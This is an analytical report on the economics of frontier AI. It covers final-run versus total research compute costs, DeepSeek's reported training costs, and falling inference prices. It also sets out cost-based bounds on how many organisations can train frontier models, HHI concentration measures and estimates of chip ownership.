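Another widely reported price, the cost of getting a given level of performance from an AI model, has fallen even faster. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, a Portuguese account of a September 2026 Epoch AI study by Luke Emberson and David Roodman, reports that this cost has fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or by a factor of 13 a year. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 reached a certain score on a test of doctoral-level science questions at about $0.30 per question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score at $0.0004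 per question.

These are prices for using models. Clubic's *L’IA coûte 725 fois moins cher* points out that the study doesn't measure what companies spend on training, though readers could easily mistake "AI is 13 times cheaper" for a claim about who can build it.

Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that the price of using AI can fall while the cost of training it rises. A developer can make a model cheaper to run by storing its weights with less precision, or by training a smaller model to imitate a larger one, which somebody must first pay to train. Competition can also lower the price without changing any technical cost. The study suggests, without testing the idea, that a company can charge extra for a new capability only until its rivals catch up.

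Economists don't agree on how fast the price of use has fallen either. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) analysed 21,024 posted prices for AI services. After adjusting for model quality, Zhu found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The data didn't establish any fall in the price per completed task. Emberson and Roodman followed the cheapest model that could reach each score, as if customers switched whenever something cheaper appeared. Most customers probably don't switch that often, and Zhu's index covers the range of models on sale.

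Sometimes the costs of training and use even move in opposite directions. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress* compares two models that the Chinese company Alibaba released about seven and a half months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, performed better than Qwen2.5-72B and took about a tenth of the compute to train. But it was more expensive to use, because it cost about the same per token and needed many more tokens to answer a question.

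## What the cost of the final training run leaves out

The $490 million estimate for Grok 4, like nearly all the training costs discussed so far, covers only the final training run. A developer has usually used a lot of compute before that run starts. It has trained smaller models to compare designs and mixtures of data, and some of those runs will have crashed or given poor results. It may also have used another model to generate training data, or finished models that it never released. Research compute is the total compute used for all of this work, including the final run.

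The cost of the final training run also leaves out the pay of researchers and engineers, which often includes shares, and the cost of buying or licensing data and testing the finished model for faults. Once the model is on sale, answering customers takes additional compute. Cottier and colleagues acknowledge that even their fullest estimates leave out the cost of acquiring data.

A newcomer could avoid some of these costs. If it releases the weights and lets other people run the model, it pays nothing for inference. Public datasets can replace some purchased data, and published research can replace some experiments. But it still needs engineers who can keep thousands of chips working together, and it has to test the model at least enough to tell whether the training worked. It will probably also have more failed runs than an experienced developer.

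### How much research compute goes into final runs

Epoch AI first estimated the share for OpenAI, which spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024. Epoch based that total on documents OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, so the last quarter is a projection. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, but OpenAI was spreading the research cost over several years in its accounts. Epoch assumed two years and doubled the $1 billion. If the period was three years, the total would be $6 billion.

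Epoch estimates a cost of about $500 million for the final training runs of models that OpenAI released or announced between spring 2024 and March 2025. Most of that cost probably came from GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks OpenAI trained it on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days, at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. Multiplying the geometric midpoints of those ranges gives about 185 million chip-hours and $390 million.

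One company in one year is weak evidence about the rest of the industry. In January 2026, two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, listed their shares in Hong Kong and had to publish their compute spending. Denain and Wu (2026) compared all three companies in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*. The multiplier in the last column is research compute divided by the cost of final runs.

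| Developer | Research compute | Period of spending | Models counted | Share spent on final runs | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 2024 | Released from spring 2024 to March 2025 | 9.6% | about 10 |
| MiniMax | $141 million | October 2024 to September 2025 | Released in 2025 | 22.6% | about 4 |
| Z.ai | $216 million | July 2024 to June 2025 | Released from October 2024 to September 2025 | 12.3% | about 8 |

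Denain and Wu counted models released about three months after the spending, because developers pay for compute before a model comes out. The Chinese companies' prospectuses listed the research compute but not the cost of the final runs. Denain and Wu estimated that cost from each model's FLOP, assuming a price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour and 15% to 35% utilisation in pre-training. Utilisation is lower in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model tries to solve problems and an algorithm rewards good answers. They put it at 5% to 20% in their main text but 1% to 10% in their appendix. Halving the utilisation doubles the estimated cost of that stage.

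MiniMax's share is the least certain because much of it depends on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose final training run could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, the share falls to 12.2%, close to Z.ai's, although that calculation still includes the cost of the research behind them.

The total for MiniMax's research compute is also doubtful. In a separate breakdown of company spending, Epoch AI gives $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, more than Denain and Wu give for the twelve months ending on the same date. At that pace, MiniMax would have spent about $189 million on research compute over the full twelve months. Final runs would then have taken about 17% of it, for a multiplier of 6.

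Z.ai's share may also be too high because its $216 million total covers fees paid to outside compute suppliers but not the cost of its own hardware. Including that cost would raise the total and lower the share.

These are also shares of spending, which differ from shares of computation because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs do. Chips sit idle between jobs and while researchers fix errors. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on final runs at 30% utilisation and $90 million on experiments at 15%. The final runs account for 10% of the spending but about 18% of the operations.

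None of these problems is large enough to make final runs the main use of research compute at any of the three companies. The difference between a multiplier of 4 and one of 8 is much less certain.

### Why the multipliers have grown

In 2024, Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took 1.2 to 4 times as much compute as its final run, with a median of 2.2. They had little evidence, most of it from models released between 2020 and 2022. Training the smaller versions of GPT-3 added about 14% to the compute of the main run. The developers of OPT-175B put their total cost at roughly twice that of the largest run. For BLOOM, smaller models took about 63% of the total compute, which implies a multiplier of 2.7.

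Denain and Wu's multipliers of about 4, 8 and 10 are all at or above the top of that range. Experiments may well have become more important since 2022, but the two studies also measure different things. The 2024 multiplier covers the work that went into one model. The newer ones are a company's whole research bill divided by the cost of the models it released, so they include research for later models and for ideas that never worked. A fast-growing company will have a high multiplier partly because it is paying for models that will come out long after the period ends.

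Multiplying Grok 4's $490 million by ten therefore does not give the cost of developing Grok 4. The result, $4.9 billion, is closer to the annual research budget of a company that completes one run of that size and spends as OpenAI did in 2024.

### DeepSeek's $5.6 million

DeepSeek-V3 is probably the best-known case of people mistaking the cost of a final run for the cost of a model. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, a chip made for the Chinese market. According to Heise's *DeepSeek*, the company trained the model on 2,048 of these chips and assumed a rental price of $2 an hour:

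2.788 million chip-hours × $2 = $5.576 million

This is a hypothetical rental cost, and DeepSeek did not claim to have paid it. If each chip cost $30,000, including its share of the server and network, buying the cluster would have cost about $61 million.

The number of chip-hours is plausible. V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. At six operations per active weight per token, training took about 3.3×10²⁴ FLOP. To finish in that many chip-hours, each chip would have had to average about 330 trillion operations a second. That is a third of its rated 16-bit speed, well within what other developers achieve.

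DeepSeek also stated that it had left out the cost of "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". In an ablation experiment, researchers remove or change one part of a design to find out how much it contributes. Interconnects' *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models* points out that only three to five other laboratories had done this kind of engineering well. A newcomer with the same 2,048 chips would probably need more than 2.788 million chip-hours to get the same result, even if it knew the design in advance.

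Outside estimates put DeepSeek's hardware at tens of thousands of chips, some of which may be rented or shared, and nobody outside the company can check the number. If DeepSeek had access to 20,000 chips, those chips could have supplied all of V3's chip-hours in six days. Using them for a year at $2 per chip-hour would cost $350 million. Estimates of V3's real cost are just as uncertain. The Decoder's *Deepseek says training its R1 model cost just $294,000* gives a range from tens of millions to several hundred million dollars, depending on the source.

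The $294,000 in that headline is for R1, the reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3 and released in January 2025. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) breaks the cost down, again at $2 an hour:

| Stage | H800-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Training R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1 | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating training examples | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| Training R1 | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

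R1's cost could reasonably be given as $82,000 for its final training stage, $294,000 including the preparation, or $5.9 million also including V3. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* says the $294,000 is on top of the roughly $6 million for V3. None of these figures includes DeepSeek's earlier trials on A100s with a smaller model of 30 billion parameters.

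Grok 4's $490 million training cost is about 1,700 times the $294,000 reported for DeepSeek's R1. Including the cost of V3, the model R1 was built on, lowers the ratio to about 80. Neither ratio measures how much compute each company had, because both cover only the final training runs.

### Staff and inference in company accounts

Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of research staff for GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra. Staff pay, including shares, made up 29% to 49% of each model's development cost, and computing hardware made up nearly all the rest. The researchers had to guess how much people earned and how much time they spent on the model. For three of the four models, they assumed that a typical listed contributor had spent a fifth of their working time on it. They thought Gemini Ultra's 49% was unusually high, partly because Google's own chips are cheap and partly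 because 941 people were listed as contributors.

These figures are now history, since the newest of the four models came out in 2023. Company accounts provide more recent ones, and Epoch AI's breakdown of the two Chinese prospectuses covers part of 2025:

| Spending | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research compute | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
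| Inference | $38 million (12%) | $9 million (3%) |
| Staff | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Other | $86 million (27%) | $48 million (15%) |
| Total | $314 million | $312 million |

Staff costs are a smaller share of spending here than in the 2024 study, but these totals include inference, marketing and all other company expenses. If only staff and research compute are counted, staff costs make up 25% of spending at MiniMax and 28% at Z.ai, just below the 2024 study's range.

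Anthropic's accounts show the same kinds of spending at a much larger scale. According to Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings*, the company spent $7.33 billion on compute and infrastructure in 2025, out of operating expenses of $12.65 billion. Epoch AI had earlier estimated $6.8 billion for compute and $9.7 billion for all expenses from press reports. The compute estimate was 7% too low, which is mildly reassuring about the press reports behind OpenAI's $5 billion figure, but the estimate for total expenses was 23% too low.

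The filing also shows that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, including $2.38 billion to serve paying customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that free use of Claude took at most $640 million. This leaves at least $5.93 billion for training, research and Anthropic's own use of its models, enough to pay for twelve runs the size of Grok 4's.

Nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the $5.93 billion went into final runs. If the share was the same as OpenAI's in 2024, final runs cost about $570 million, and if it was the same as MiniMax's, they cost $1.3 billion. Anthropic describes its compute as "a single, shared resource across all workloads" and does not explain how it divides that compute among them. The same chip may serve customers in the afternoon and run experiments at night, so even Anthropic's own division may be somewhat arbitrary.

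Inference also brings in money for research. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books* reports that Anthropic made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the April to June quarter of 2026. By then, its customers were paying for its experiments as well as their own use of Claude. A newcomer that avoids the cost of inference by giving its model away also gives up this income, and must fund its research through investors or a grant.

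### Smaller runs on bigger budgets

A developer's final training runs can get smaller while its total compute grows. Epoch AI has concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, released that February.

OpenAI's compute budget was growing fast at the time. By Epoch AI's figures, it spent about $6.8 billion on research compute and inference in 2024. Epoch's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* says that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, which implies around $17 billion for 2025. OpenAI's audited accounts point to a similar figure. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* reports that they show costs of $34 billion in 2025, close to half of which went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest compute supplier. Some of those payments may have been for things other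 than compute.

Suppose a developer called Juniper trains a very large model in its first year. In its second year, its researchers find that a mid-sized model improves more with longer reinforcement learning, but they need hundreds of experiments to learn how to do this well. The smaller model is also cheaper to run and attracts many more customers.

| Use of Juniper's compute | Year 1, million chip-hours | Year 2, million chip-hours |
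|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 60 | 40 |
| Other research | 140 | 360 |
| Inference | 100 | 400 |
| Total | 300 | 800 |

Juniper's access to compute grew by a factor of 2.7, but someone who judged it by the final training runs would think it had fallen by a third. The final run's share of total compute fell from 20% to 5%. Juniper could have trained a far larger model in its second year, and a rival that matched its 40-million-hour run would still have had much less compute.

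### What a follower can copy

If most research compute goes to finding out what works, a follower that already knows what works could save most of the money. Suppose a leader spends $1 billion on research compute, including $100 million on the final run. A competitor that learned the whole training recipe could in principle repeat the run for $100 million. The cost of the final run would then be a good guide to what a follower needs to spend, even though it badly understates what the leader spent.

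Some developers have built systems similar to a leading one within months, using less training compute. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) describes how a small academic team built RoseTTAFold, a system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of the release of Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 2. The team had only a general idea of AlphaFold 2's design. RoseTTAFold used roughly half as much training compute but was less accurate, scoring about 80% on one measure, compared with 90% for AlphaFold 2. Several companies also produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first, o1. Epoch estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, used about a tenth of o1's training compute, but calls its figure for o1 a speculative guess.

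Epoch nevertheless doubts that copying can make up for having a tenth of the leaders' compute. The leaders can also adopt what DeepSeek publishes and use it on far more chips. Even a follower that understood a new method immediately would need perhaps three months for its own training run, while the leaders kept improving. Epoch also points out that MiniMax and Z.ai still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, which they would be unlikely to do if copying could replace the experiments.

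That last argument is weaker than it looks, because MiniMax and Z.ai are trying to sell new products, and some of their experiments are presumably meant to get ahead of other companies. Their spending shows what an ambitious follower chooses to do, but a university that only wanted to reproduce last year's model might need far fewer experiments.

Denain and Wu checked their own figures for evidence of copying. A follower that could skip experiments by copying should use a larger share of its research compute for final runs than a leader does. MiniMax's 22.6% fits this, but Z.ai's 12.3% is hard to distinguish from OpenAI's 9.6%. With three companies and wide error ranges, they considered the comparison inconclusive.

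Epoch considers distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, the most effective way to catch up. Anthropic has accused MiniMax of collecting more than 13 million exchanges with Claude for this purpose. Distillation can work with little data. DeepSeek used about 4 billion tokens to pass R1's reasoning skills to smaller models, about 0.03% as many as it used to train V3. At the speed implied by V3's figures, one pass through that data for a model with 32 billion weights would take around 650 chip-hours and cost $1,300.

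The $1,300 covers very little of what the result required, because DeepSeek started from Qwen2.5 models that Alibaba had already trained and used answers from R1. The copies were also less capable than R1. On a test of doctoral-level science questions, R1 scored 71.5%, the 32-billion-weight copy 62.1% and a copy with 1.5 billion weights 33.8%.

Epoch tentatively thinks distillation could make a follower's compute go several times further, which would narrow a tenfold gap without closing it. A follower would still need its own large-scale reinforcement learning to match the leaders' reasoning on a wide range of tasks. It would also depend on the leaders continuing to sell access to their best models.

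## Why training cost gives a lower bound on concentration, and when it fails

The cost of the final training run leaves out most of what a developer spends, but it can still support a firm conclusion about concentration because it sets a minimum for the total. If training a frontier model costs at least $100 million, and only twelve organisations can afford that, then no more than twelve can train one. Including the omitted costs could lower that limit but not raise it.

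### The argument in steps

1. Anyone who trains a frontier model must bear a cost of at least c.
2. At most N organisations can bear c.
3. Therefore at most N organisations can train a frontier model.
4. A developer also needs experiments, a supply of chips, skilled staff and legal permission. These requirements can remove organisations from the list but cannot add any.

Parts of this argument are already in print. Cottier and colleagues estimate c and write that "only a handful of large companies and government institutions" could afford runs costing over a billion dollars, though they do not tally budgets. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, list data, computing power, talent and trade secrets as further barriers to entry. This report reconstructs the conditions under which c is a minimum and the later step from a count to an index of inequality.

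Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, come closest to making the whole argument, but they use shares of compute instead of dollars. They reason that if the year's largest run takes a share s of all the compute used to train released models, at most 1/s developers can train at that scale. A share of 50% allows at most two developers, and a share of 5% allows at most twenty. By their figures, Gemini Ultra took about 37% of the 2023 total, which leaves room for only two.

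That limit is too strict, because chips that do other work could also train models. Kumar and Manning assume that training released models uses about 40% of AI compute. A run that uses half of that 40% uses a fifth of all AI compute, so the world's chips could support five such runs if their owners used them for nothing else.

In the dollar version, the hard part is finding N, which has to include everyone who could pay, not only today's AI developers. Korinek and Vipra (2024) point out in *Concentrating Intelligence* that xAI, founded in March 2023, had a model that placed it among the top three labs within 17 months. A list of AI companies from the start of 2023 would have missed it. Epoch AI also lists a model at GPT-4's scale from Aramco, the Saudi oil company.

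Many oil companies, banks and governments could raise $100 million if they thought a frontier model was worth it. N is probably at least in the hundreds at that price, and "a handful" looks too low even at a billion dollars. If the field is as small as Cottier and colleagues suggest, requirements other than money must be part of the reason.

### From a maximum count to a minimum index

A maximum number of trainers implies a minimum level of concentration. The Herfindahl-Hirschman Index (HHI), which Akimitsu applied to chip suppliers, adds up the squares of the holders' percentage shares. Since the shares of N holders add up to 100, the average share is 100 ÷ N, and the index splits into two parts:

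HHI = 10,000 ÷ N + the sum of squared differences from the average share

The second part is zero if all the shares are equal and positive otherwise, so the HHI is at least 10,000 ÷ N. Twelve equal holders have 8.33% each, for an HHI of 833, and five equal holders have 20% each, for an HHI of 2,000. If the five instead held 60%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 5%, the HHI would be 4,150. If there are fewer than N holders, the minimum is higher.

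The minimum HHI applies to the compute used in frontier training runs over a given period, because only organisations able to train a frontier model can have a share of that compute. The minimum doesn't apply to AI chips in general, since thousands of organisations could own chips even if only five could train a frontier model.

### Twelve organisations, or four, or twenty

Suppose, hypothetically, that the published cost of a frontier model is $100 million, and twelve organisations can pay it. The whole research programme, including experiments and failed runs, costs $1 billion, and only four can pay that. Someone who knows only the published cost will correctly conclude that at most twelve organisations can train the model, but the actual number is four.

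Now suppose that the $100 million is a rental price, and that a company that already owns a suitable cluster would spend only $50 million on depreciation and electricity. Suppose also that the training method is public, so a follower can skip the research programme. Twenty organisations own such clusters and can spend $50 million, but only twelve of them could spend $100 million. All twenty can train the model, so the claim that at most twelve can do so is false.

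| Cost used as c | Organisations that can bear it | Minimum HHI |
|---|---|---|
| $50 million, the owner's cost of the final run | 20 | 500 |
| $100 million, the published rental cost | 12 | 833 |
| $1 billion, the whole research programme | 4 | 2,500 |

If the twenty shared frontier training equally, the HHI would be 500, well below the supposed minimum of 833. An owner does not need to have $100 million to train a model, even though training it means giving up $100 million in rent. An economist might count that lost rent as the model's true cost, which is a fair way to judge whether the project is worthwhile, but not whether the owner can go ahead with it.

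Overstating the cost of the final run invalidates the lower bound only if the developer's other compute spending is too small to make up the difference. The rental method gives roughly twice the amortised cost, but the companies that Denain and Wu studied spent about 4 to 10 times as much on research compute as on final runs. The rental cost of the final run is therefore probably still a safe lower bound on total compute spending for a developer that does its own research. The bound is more likely to fail for a developer that copies a published method, because it may need little more than the final run.

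### Exemptions, pooled money and dates

Some organisations can train a model without paying for it, such as Dale, the hypothetical group of universities with a grant of supercomputer time. These exemptions are a minor problem if their number is known. With k exempt organisations, the maximum number of organisations becomes N + k, so three groups like Dale would raise it from twelve to fifteen and lower the minimum HHI from 833 to 667.

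Pooling also has a calculable limit. Suppose all the organisations that cannot afford $100 million alone have $600 million between them. They can form at most six groups that each raise $100 million, so the maximum rises from twelve to eighteen.

The bound is less reliable when rich organisations can fund others. The four organisations with a billion dollars each could fund ten start-ups apiece, which would make forty trainers. Similar funding does happen, though with larger sums and fewer start-ups. Microsoft had put close to $14 billion into OpenAI by late 2024, according to Korinek and Vipra. If money can move freely between organisations, the only safe maximum for the number of trainers is all the available money divided by c. Cost estimates cannot show whether forty start-ups with four backers are forty independent holders, because that depends on who controls them.

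The cost and the budgets must also be for the same date and the same level of capability. GPT-4's final training run had an amortised cost of about $40 million in 2023. If the cost of matching GPT-4 has fallen by two-thirds a year since then, it was about $1.5 million in 2026. Comparing 2026 budgets with the 2023 cost would therefore wrongly exclude every organisation with a budget between $1.5 million and $40 million.

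Even when all these conditions hold, the conclusion covers only who could train a frontier model. The market for these models could be more concentrated, since one of twelve potential trainers might serve 90% of customers. It could also be less concentrated, because hundreds of companies can sell access to the same open-weight model. Political power is even less closely tied to who can train a model, since it depends on laws, lobbying and public opinion as well as on chips.

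### Which cost to use

Amortised cost is the best choice for c because it is usually the lowest of the three standard figures. Acquisition cost is the highest, and developers don't have to pay it if they can rent. Cottier and colleagues recommend it for a different purpose, to indicate how much capital a developer needs and how much it puts at risk.

Even the amortised cost may be too high to be a minimum. A cautious user would take the bottom of its error range, using $12 million for GPT-4 instead of $40 million.

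Amortised cost can also overstate the extra money a run requires, and error ranges don't account for this. Amortised cost includes the value that chips lose during the run, but they would lose that value even if idle. An owner with idle chips therefore needs extra money only for electricity, which could have cost as little as $25 million for Grok 4.

Lowering c makes the argument safer but weakens the conclusion, because more organisations can afford a lower cost. At $25 million, the maximum number of organisations would be so large that the minimum HHI would be close to zero.

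The value of c depends on how we define a frontier model. If it means a model trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP, c is the lowest price of that much computation, and better training methods don't change it. If it means a model that reaches a certain score, c is the lowest known cost of reaching that score. DeepSeek came within three months of Grok 4 on one index with less than a hundredth of the computation, so the second definition can make c a hundred times smaller.

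### Checking the maximum against a count

If more developers have already trained a frontier model than the supposed maximum number able to do so, that maximum is wrong.

Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models* reports that by June 2025 over 30 models "from different AI developers" had passed 10²⁵ FLOP, roughly GPT-4's scale. Judging by their names, the 33 models on Epoch's detailed list come from only twelve developers. Eight are OpenAI's, six are Google's and five are Anthropic's. Epoch could not rule out that another 22 models had passed the threshold, so there may be more than twelve developers, though some of the 33 estimates are speculative.

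Twelve organisations had trained models at GPT-4's scale by mid-2025, which disproves any claim that at most ten could. Twelve is a lower bound, because others may have had the means and chosen not to.

The same list gives a much smaller number when the threshold is set relative to its largest training run, Grok 3, at 4.6×10²⁶ FLOP. Only six of the models with a numerical estimate used at least a tenth as much compute, and they came from five developers: Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. Meta's model was still in training. Counting the models without an estimate would not add a developer, because they all belong to OpenAI or Google.

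Epoch AI counts a model as frontier if it ranked in the top five by training compute when it was released. This definition is common but useless for this check, because at any moment there are five such models, regardless of how many developers could have trained one.

### Why a fixed threshold lets more developers in

Suppose the leading developer trains a model with 10²⁶ FLOP and a smaller rival, Larch, trains one with 5×10²⁵. The leader then increases its compute by a factor of 4.6 a year, the recent trend for the largest runs, while Larch doubles its compute each year. After one year Larch reaches 10²⁶ FLOP, so it counts as a new entrant above that threshold. After two years Larch uses 2×10²⁶ FLOP and the leader uses about 2.1×10²⁷, so Larch has fallen from half of the leader's compute to less than a tenth.

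A fixed threshold gets easier to pass because chips improve and budgets grow. Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* gives these two reasons for the rise in known models above 10²³ FLOP, from 2 in 2017 to 127 in 2024.

Kumar and Manning forecast both kinds of count. These are their median figures:

| Models counted | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of the year | 45 | 77 | 117 | 165 |
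| All models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the end of the year | 7 | 24 | 47 | 81 |
| New models that year within a factor of ten of the largest | 14 | 15 | 16 | 15 |

The 90% intervals for 2028 are wide, at 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ FLOP and 7 to 35 new models near the largest. The table also exaggerates the contrast, because the top two rows are running totals, which can never fall, while the bottom row counts only each year's new models. But the number of new models above 10²⁶ FLOP each year still rises, from 7 in 2025 to about 34 in 2028.

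The flat bottom row is weak evidence that the frontier will stay exclusive. Kumar and Manning assume that the largest run's share of training compute follows the same distribution in every year from 2025 to 2028, and they divide the rest among smaller models in a stable pattern. These assumptions almost guarantee a roughly constant number of models near the largest.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a wide range of scenarios for how many models will be trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute. There have typically been three a year since 2010. The middle scenario has 11 in 2030, and the extreme scenarios have 3 and 56. In the lowest scenario, only one or two developers keep investing at the required level, yet the number of models above 10²⁶ FLOP still reaches 61. Many models can therefore exceed a fixed threshold even when very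 few developers are still investing enough to stay at the frontier. These figures all count models, and Epoch leaves a forecast of the number of developers to future work.

### The case that most useful AI is cheap

Jernite and Luccioni (2026), in *AI's Never Just One Thing*, argue that the largest training runs are a poor guide to who can build AI. Both work at Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models. They estimate that most models of commercial or scientific importance cost far less than $100 million to train. OLMo 3.1, a mid-sized language model, used about $2.75 million of compute, and an IBM model with 8 billion weights used $1.7 million. They suggest that hundreds or thousands of companies already have software budgets large enough for a mid-sized model.

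Specialised models can be cheaper still if someone else has trained the base model. The Chinese company Weibo spent only $7,800 on the final training stage of VibeThinker, a small coding model. It could spend so little because Alibaba had already spent about $410,000 training the general model and another $25,000 adapting it to mathematics, and had released the weights.

This is all consistent with a maximum on the number of frontier trainers. But that maximum is irrelevant to many people who worry about access, because they don't need a nine-figure training run.

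Jernite and Luccioni's figures for large open-weight models are a more direct challenge. They put the training compute for these models at $1.5 million to $35 million. The highest figure is for Kimi K2.5, which they consider arguably the strongest. They also note that large open-weight models share some of the top benchmark positions with closed models such as GPT-4.5, whose compute they put at $334 million. If that makes Kimi K2.5 a frontier model, then c is at most $35 million, and a maximum based on $334 million is invalid.

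Their method strengthens this challenge by deliberately using high estimates for open models, but it also counts only the main training run, which weakens the challenge. They say that this run accounts for at least half of the compute cost wherever developers have reported both figures. Denain and Wu found much smaller shares, though they were measuring against a company's total research spending. Even if Kimi K2.5 cost ten times its estimated $35 million to develop, the total would be about the same as the cost of GPT-4.5's final run alone.

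The objection holds when someone defines the frontier by benchmark scores and takes c from the most expensive closed model. It does not affect a maximum for runs above a stated amount of compute.

### Do high fixed costs keep the field small?

A company that can pay to train one model may still be unable to stay in the business. Vipra and Korinek argued in 2023 that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one company could supply everyone more cheaply than several could. Training is a large fixed cost, while each additional answer costs little, so a developer's average cost falls as it gains customers. A newcomer therefore has to reach a large scale quickly to compete. Vipra and Korinek expected intense competition behind the frontier, where costs were too low to keep new companies out for long.

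Fixed costs can limit how many developers stay in business. Suppose customers pay developers a total of $12 billion a year more than it costs to answer their requests, and each developer must spend $2 billion a year to keep up with the frontier. At most six developers can break even. If a price war cuts the $12 billion to $4 billion, at most two can. If demand and fixed costs both double, the maximum stays at six. Because the maximum depends on revenue as well as cost, it can rise while training gets more expensive.

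By November 2024, 16 labs had models that ranked above the original GPT-4 on a popular leaderboard based on users' preferences. Korinek and Vipra contrasted this with the large lead GPT-4 had held when they first wrote. But the original GPT-4 is a fixed threshold, so 16 labs passing it matches what they predicted in their first paper for models behind the frontier.

The scores at the top of the leaderboard fit the monopoly prediction less well, since they implied that users would prefer the leading model to the fourth-ranked one only about 58% of the time. Prices barely covered the cost of answering requests. This was close to Bertrand competition, in which sellers of near-identical products undercut each other until nobody makes a profit. Korinek and Vipra still thought that economies of scale could concentrate the market later. Developers cannot recover their training costs at such prices,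 so some must eventually leave, charge more, or rely on other income. Meta could give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising.

More recent figures show further entry. The OECD policy brief *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) counts 47 developers of language models in April 2026, up from 9 in January 2024. Over three years, the number of developers on what the OECD calls the AI Economic Frontier rose from 2 to 8, and they typically stayed there for only a few months.

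A model is on that frontier if no other model of the same quality is cheaper to use. A small, cheap model can qualify, so the eight developers may not all be able to train the most compute-intensive models. Even so, the market still had more than one supplier after three years of rising training costs, and the prediction of natural monopoly looks weaker than it did in 2023.

The OECD nevertheless calls the market "highly oligopolistic" and expects the risks to competition to grow, mainly because so few companies supply chips and cloud computing. New developers do not remove that risk if they all depend on the same suppliers. Marciniak similarly notes that several competing models may run on one company's cloud or chips.

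## How the cost-based picture compares with data on who owns and uses the chips

Training cost can at best set an upper limit on how many organisations can train a frontier model. It does not show who has the rest of the world's AI chips, so outsiders have to estimate that separately. In April 2026 Epoch AI announced estimates of who owns AI chips, and in September it added estimates of how much compute five leading developers use.

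These estimates don't match the ranking that cost figures suggest. xAI, whose Grok 4 training run is among the most expensive with a public estimate, had the least compute of the five developers at the end of 2025. OpenAI, which owned almost none of the compute it used, probably had the most.

### From sales figures to owners

Ownership estimates begin with the number of chips each manufacturer has sold. Nvidia's revenue from AI computing hardware was $102.3 billion in the year to January 2025. Epoch AI estimates the number of chips sold from such revenue totals, using prices and what Nvidia tells investors about its product mix.

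The harder step is dividing the chips among buyers. Nvidia has told investors that its largest cloud customers bring in about half of its data-centre revenue, but it doesn't give each one's share. Epoch AI takes the shares from financial analysts, who put Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue, and compares them with each company's capital spending on equipment and buildings. This comparison led Epoch to put Meta's share of Nvidia's data-centre revenue at about 13% in 2025, up from 11% in 2024. If the share had stayed at 11%, Nvidia hardware would have made up a smaller part of Meta's capital spending than the year before, which Epoch thought unlikely because Meta was investing heavily in AI.

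CoreWeave is easier to measure than some other owners because it publishes the power capacity of its data centres. From this, Epoch estimates that it was running 781,000 H100e at the end of 2025. At typical rents, CoreWeave's growing fleet would have earned about $4.9 billion that year, close to its actual revenue of $5.1 billion.

Epoch credits Google and Amazon with all the chips they design themselves, but it can't list every owner of Nvidia chips. Roughly a quarter of Nvidia's computing capacity belongs to owners it doesn't list individually, including dozens of smaller cloud companies and projects backed by national governments. Epoch counts a chip when its maker books the sale, even if the chip is still at a server assembler's factory or waiting for a data centre to open.

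All these totals are in H100e, a unit that compares chips by their maximum speed at 8-bit arithmetic. A Google TPUv7 counts as 2.3 H100s, and an Amazon Trainium2 as about two-thirds of an H100. The unit doesn't account for memory, networking or software, so two fleets with the same H100e total may train a model at quite different speeds.

An H100e total also includes chips that nobody could use together. Meta owned more than 700,000 H100e at the end of 2024 and had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), the largest training run Meta disclosed in 2025 used only 32,000.

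### Five companies with 71% of the chips

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracks, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had about a quarter of the world total, or 5 million H100 equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). TPUs made up almost 4 million of those H100 equivalents.

These shares imply a minimum HHI for ownership of about 1,150, assuming the other four hyperscalers divide their 46% equally and every other owner is too small to affect the index. US competition agencies consider a market highly concentrated above 1,800. A less equal division would raise the index, but probably not that far. A handful of companies therefore own most of the chips, but none is close to owning a majority alone.

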